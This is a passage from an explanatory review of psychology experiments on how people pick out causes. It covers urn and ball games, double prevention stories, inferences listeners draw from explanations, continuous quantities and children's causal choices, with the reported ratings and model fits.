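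The 356 participants rated the ball from the middle urn highest, as in an earlier experiment by Quillien and Lucas. Ratings of the rarest and most common balls did not differ reliably. So neither rarity nor commonness alone determines which event people rate highest.

The correlation measure explains why. The player nearly always gets a coloured ball from the 0.95 urn and almost never gets one from the 0.05 urn, so winning usually depends on the middle urn. The middle urn determines whether the player wins when exactly one of the other two urns yields a coloured ball, which has a probability of 0.905. For each of the other urns, the corresponding probability is 0.5. When the measure gives no weight to what actually happened, the middle ball has a correlation of 0.91 with winning, and each of the others has a correlation of 0.22.

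Icard and colleagues' original formula gives a different answer. Removing any one of John's three balls would leave him with two, so no ball was necessary. Each ball's causal strength is then its probability multiplied by the probability that it would be sufficient. This comes to 0.05 for the rarest ball, 0.48 for the middle one and 0.50 for the most common, so the most common ball is the strongest cause by a small margin.

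### Pairs of causes

Participants also rated explanations that cited two balls, such as "John won because he drew colored balls from boxes A and B". They rated the middle ball paired with the most common ball much higher than the middle ball paired with the rarest. They therefore weren't just adding or averaging their ratings of the individual balls, which would have made the two pairs equal. Their preference fits the fact that people usually win the game by drawing exactly the middle and most common balls.

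In a second experiment, with 311 participants, John could win with two purple balls or two yellow ones. The probabilities of a purple ball from urns A and B were 0.7 and 0.1, and those of a yellow ball from urns C and D were 0.2 and 0.9. When John drew a coloured ball from all four urns, participants rated the rarer balls, B and C, as the best single causes. But they rated pairs of the same colour higher (7.02 on average) than mixed pairs such as B and C (4.90 on average).

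Neither sampling model predicted these ratings well. The correlation model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.45, and those of Icard and colleagues' model at −0.18. Participants seem to have cared about which balls the rules combine, as well as how strongly each pair was associated with winning. This is reasonable, since A and B together satisfy one of the winning conditions, while B and C together satisfy neither.

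Participants did not always rate longer explanations higher. In another round, John drew coloured balls from A, B and D but not from C, and D's ball contributed nothing to his win. All but 51 participants gave the pair A and B the highest possible rating, and adding D to an explanation lowered its rating. More than half gave D alone the lowest possible rating, as expected if people first rule out events with no influence on the outcome, such as Billy's throw at the bottle. But about 45% rated D higher, so many participants apparently gave it some credit.

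### Explaining a loss

The models at first failed completely for cases where John loses. He loses if he misses at least one purple ball and at least one yellow one. When he draws white balls from all four urns, the white balls from A and B are each enough to prevent a purple win, and those from C and D are each enough to prevent a yellow win. Within each pair the structure is disjunctive, so people should prefer the more common white balls, from B and C, but participants preferred the rarer ones, from A and D. They also rated groups of three white balls above pairs (7.37 against 6.25), although any group of three includes an unnecessary ball.

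Konuk and colleagues suggest that people judge losses as if losing required a white ball from every urn. They compare this with "The boys didn't do their homework", which usually means that none of them did, rather than that at least one didn't. They think participants understood the rules but judged causes against a stricter condition for losing. When the researchers assumed that people apply this condition in 77% of the rounds they imagine, the models' correlations with the average ratings rose from −0.38 to 0.82 for the correlation model and from −0.42 to 0.87 for Icard and colleagues' model.

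This is a large improvement, but Konuk and colleagues included losses for exploratory purposes and offer the explanation tentatively. Other evidence suggests that the explanation does not apply to simpler cases. *Does normality influence children's causal selections?* (Ozdemir and Walker, 2025) reports experiments in which adults saw a music box that plays only if two stars both spin. When neither star spins, either failure is enough to explain the silence. If people thought silence required both failures, they should have chosen the more surprising failure as the cause. Instead, between 79% and 86% of adults in disjunctive cases chose the normal event across three experiments, and their choices did not differ reliably between successes and failures. People may use the stricter picture only when the rules are so complicated that the real conditions for losing are hard to keep in mind.

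### An event that never happened

Normality can affect causal ratings even when the abnormal event does not occur. O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention* with a story in which Mike accidentally knocks against a bottle in a bar. Jack is about to catch it when Peter pushes him, and the bottle falls and spills. The spill depended on both Mike and Peter, but people usually rate someone in Mike's position as more of a cause. Some philosophers and psychologists have concluded that people look for a transfer of force, which connects Mike, but not Peter, to the bottle.

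The researchers varied how normal it would have been for Jack to catch the bottle by describing him either as a skilled juggler who could reach it easily or as slow and hardly able to reach it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 626 participants gave Mike 0.69 and Peter 0.60 when Jack was a juggler, and 0.80 and 0.53 when he was slow. The sampling models predict this change, because Peter's push makes a difference only in imagined worlds where Jack tries to save the bottle. A theory based only on transfers of force has no obvious explanation for it, because Jack never touched the bottle in either version.

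However, a slow Jack might have dropped the bottle anyway, so participants may simply have doubted that Peter's push mattered. A second experiment included a story without this problem, in which James gets tired after a morning of paperwork because a barista secretly gives him decaffeinated coffee. Some participants read that he drinks coffee after lunch every day, and others that he almost never does, but ordinary coffee would have kept him awake in either case. In four of the experiment's five stories, participants rated someone in the barista's position higher as a cause than the original cause when the thwarted event was normal. Results varied much more when it was abnormal, and the evidence for the predicted change across all five stories was only moderate.

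### What an explanation tells a listener

Because people choose causes in a regular way, listeners can learn more from an explanation than the speaker says. Suppose that Suzy needs to pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school and is good at only one of them. If she says "I got into med school because I passed anatomy", a listener would naturally infer that anatomy was her weak subject.

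Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg (2022), in *Inference From Explanation*, tested such inferences with the motion detector and with animations of billiard balls. In the animations, each of two balls must pass a blocker before it can knock a third ball through a gate. One gets past its blocker 80% of the time and the other 20%. Participants first chose an explanation themselves. In the first experiment, with 154 participants, 89% chose the abnormal event when the outcome needed both events, and 32% when either was enough.

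Participants then learned that someone called Ben had seen a similar scene and cited one of the events as the cause. They knew the causal structure but not which event was abnormal. On a scale where 100 meant certainty that Ben had cited the abnormal event, the average answer was 85 if the outcome needed both events and 41 if either was enough.

The second experiment, with 143 participants, reversed the task. Participants knew which event was abnormal and had to infer the structure. This time 87% had themselves chosen the abnormal event in conjunctive cases and 33% in disjunctive ones. Suppose that they expected Ben to choose as they did and thought the two structures equally likely beforehand. If Ben cites the abnormal event, the probability that the structure is conjunctive is then

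0.87 × 0.5 / (0.87 × 0.5 + 0.33 × 0.5) = 0.725.

The average answer was 74 on a scale where 100 meant certainly conjunctive. If Ben cited the normal event, the same calculation gives 0.275, and the average answer was 27.

These results do not explain why people prefer abnormal causes in one structure and normal causes in the other. Kirfel and colleagues point out that listeners could infer just as much if everyone had the opposite preferences. They suggest that a good explanation identifies the event that would be most useful to intervene on. If the gate needs both balls, letting the unlikely ball through instead of stopping it raises the probability of success from 0 to 0.8, while doing the same for the likely ball raises it only from 0 to 0.2. If one ball is enough, letting the likely ball through raises the probability from 0.2 to 1, while letting the unlikely ball through raises it only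 from 0.8 to 1.

This correctly predicts which of two events people will choose. But usefulness measured this way is the event's average effect, which does not depend on how probable the event is, so it cannot be the whole explanation.

Kirfel and colleagues add that speakers may want to mention whatever the listener does not expect. In a conjunctive structure, this gives them a second reason to cite the abnormal event. In a disjunctive structure, it conflicts with the aim of pointing out the best intervention, which favours the normal event. This conflict would explain why people's preference for the normal event is weaker. It might also explain, without appeal to blame, why abnormality raised ratings more than it lowered them in Icard and colleagues' experiments.

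### Quantities

Nearly all of this research concerns events that either happen or do not, but many causes vary by degree. For example, two factories might pollute a river by together producing too much waste. In *Causation on a continuum*, Miceli, Van Rooy and colleagues (2024) asked whether people see a factory as more of a cause when it produces more waste than expected. Participants learned what was normal from repeated rounds of a story before judging one case, and the researchers varied the causal structure and the normality of each cause.

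The answer may be less clear for quantities than for single events. Duke University's page on Felipe De Brigard, one of the researchers, lists an August 2026 preprint, *The Limits of Normality Effects on Causal Judgments*, which presents evidence from continuous causes. Quantities are also a useful test of the formal theories. A correlation can be calculated as easily for amounts as for events, but Icard and colleagues' procedure starts with an event imagined as present or absent, so it would need a further rule for how much waste to imagine.

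### Children

Children may not share adults' preferences. Ozdemir and Walker describe earlier work by Jana Samland and others that adapted the pen story for five-year-olds. A bear and a hedgehog each took five pens, although hedgehogs were not allowed to take any. Like adults, the children chose the hedgehog as the cause of the problem, but unlike adults, they did so even when the hedgehog did not know the rule.

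Ozdemir and Walker removed rules and people from the task. They tested 96 children aged five to seven, with 32 in each of three experiments. In the first, one star on a music box worked every time and the other worked half the time. Adults chose the abnormal event in 78% of conjunctive cases and the normal event in 79% of disjunctive ones, but 31 of the 32 children chose the normal event, whatever the structure. In the second experiment, neither star worked every time, and 30 of the 32 children still chose the normal event.

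The third experiment replaced the music box with fans that blew balls towards a goal, so that the children could see how the outcome happened. They now chose the abnormal event in 43% of conjunctive cases and 6% of disjunctive ones. Children can therefore take both structure and probability into account even when there is no one to blame, at least when they can see the mechanism. However, 43% is no more than guessing would produce, so the children did not show the adult preference for the abnormal event.

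Ozdemir and Walker suggest that a visible mechanism helps children imagine how things could have gone differently. In the first two experiments, the children may simply have matched a working music box with the star that usually worked. The question also forced them to choose, although two thirds of the children in the first experiment initially answered "both", which agrees with Mill's view.
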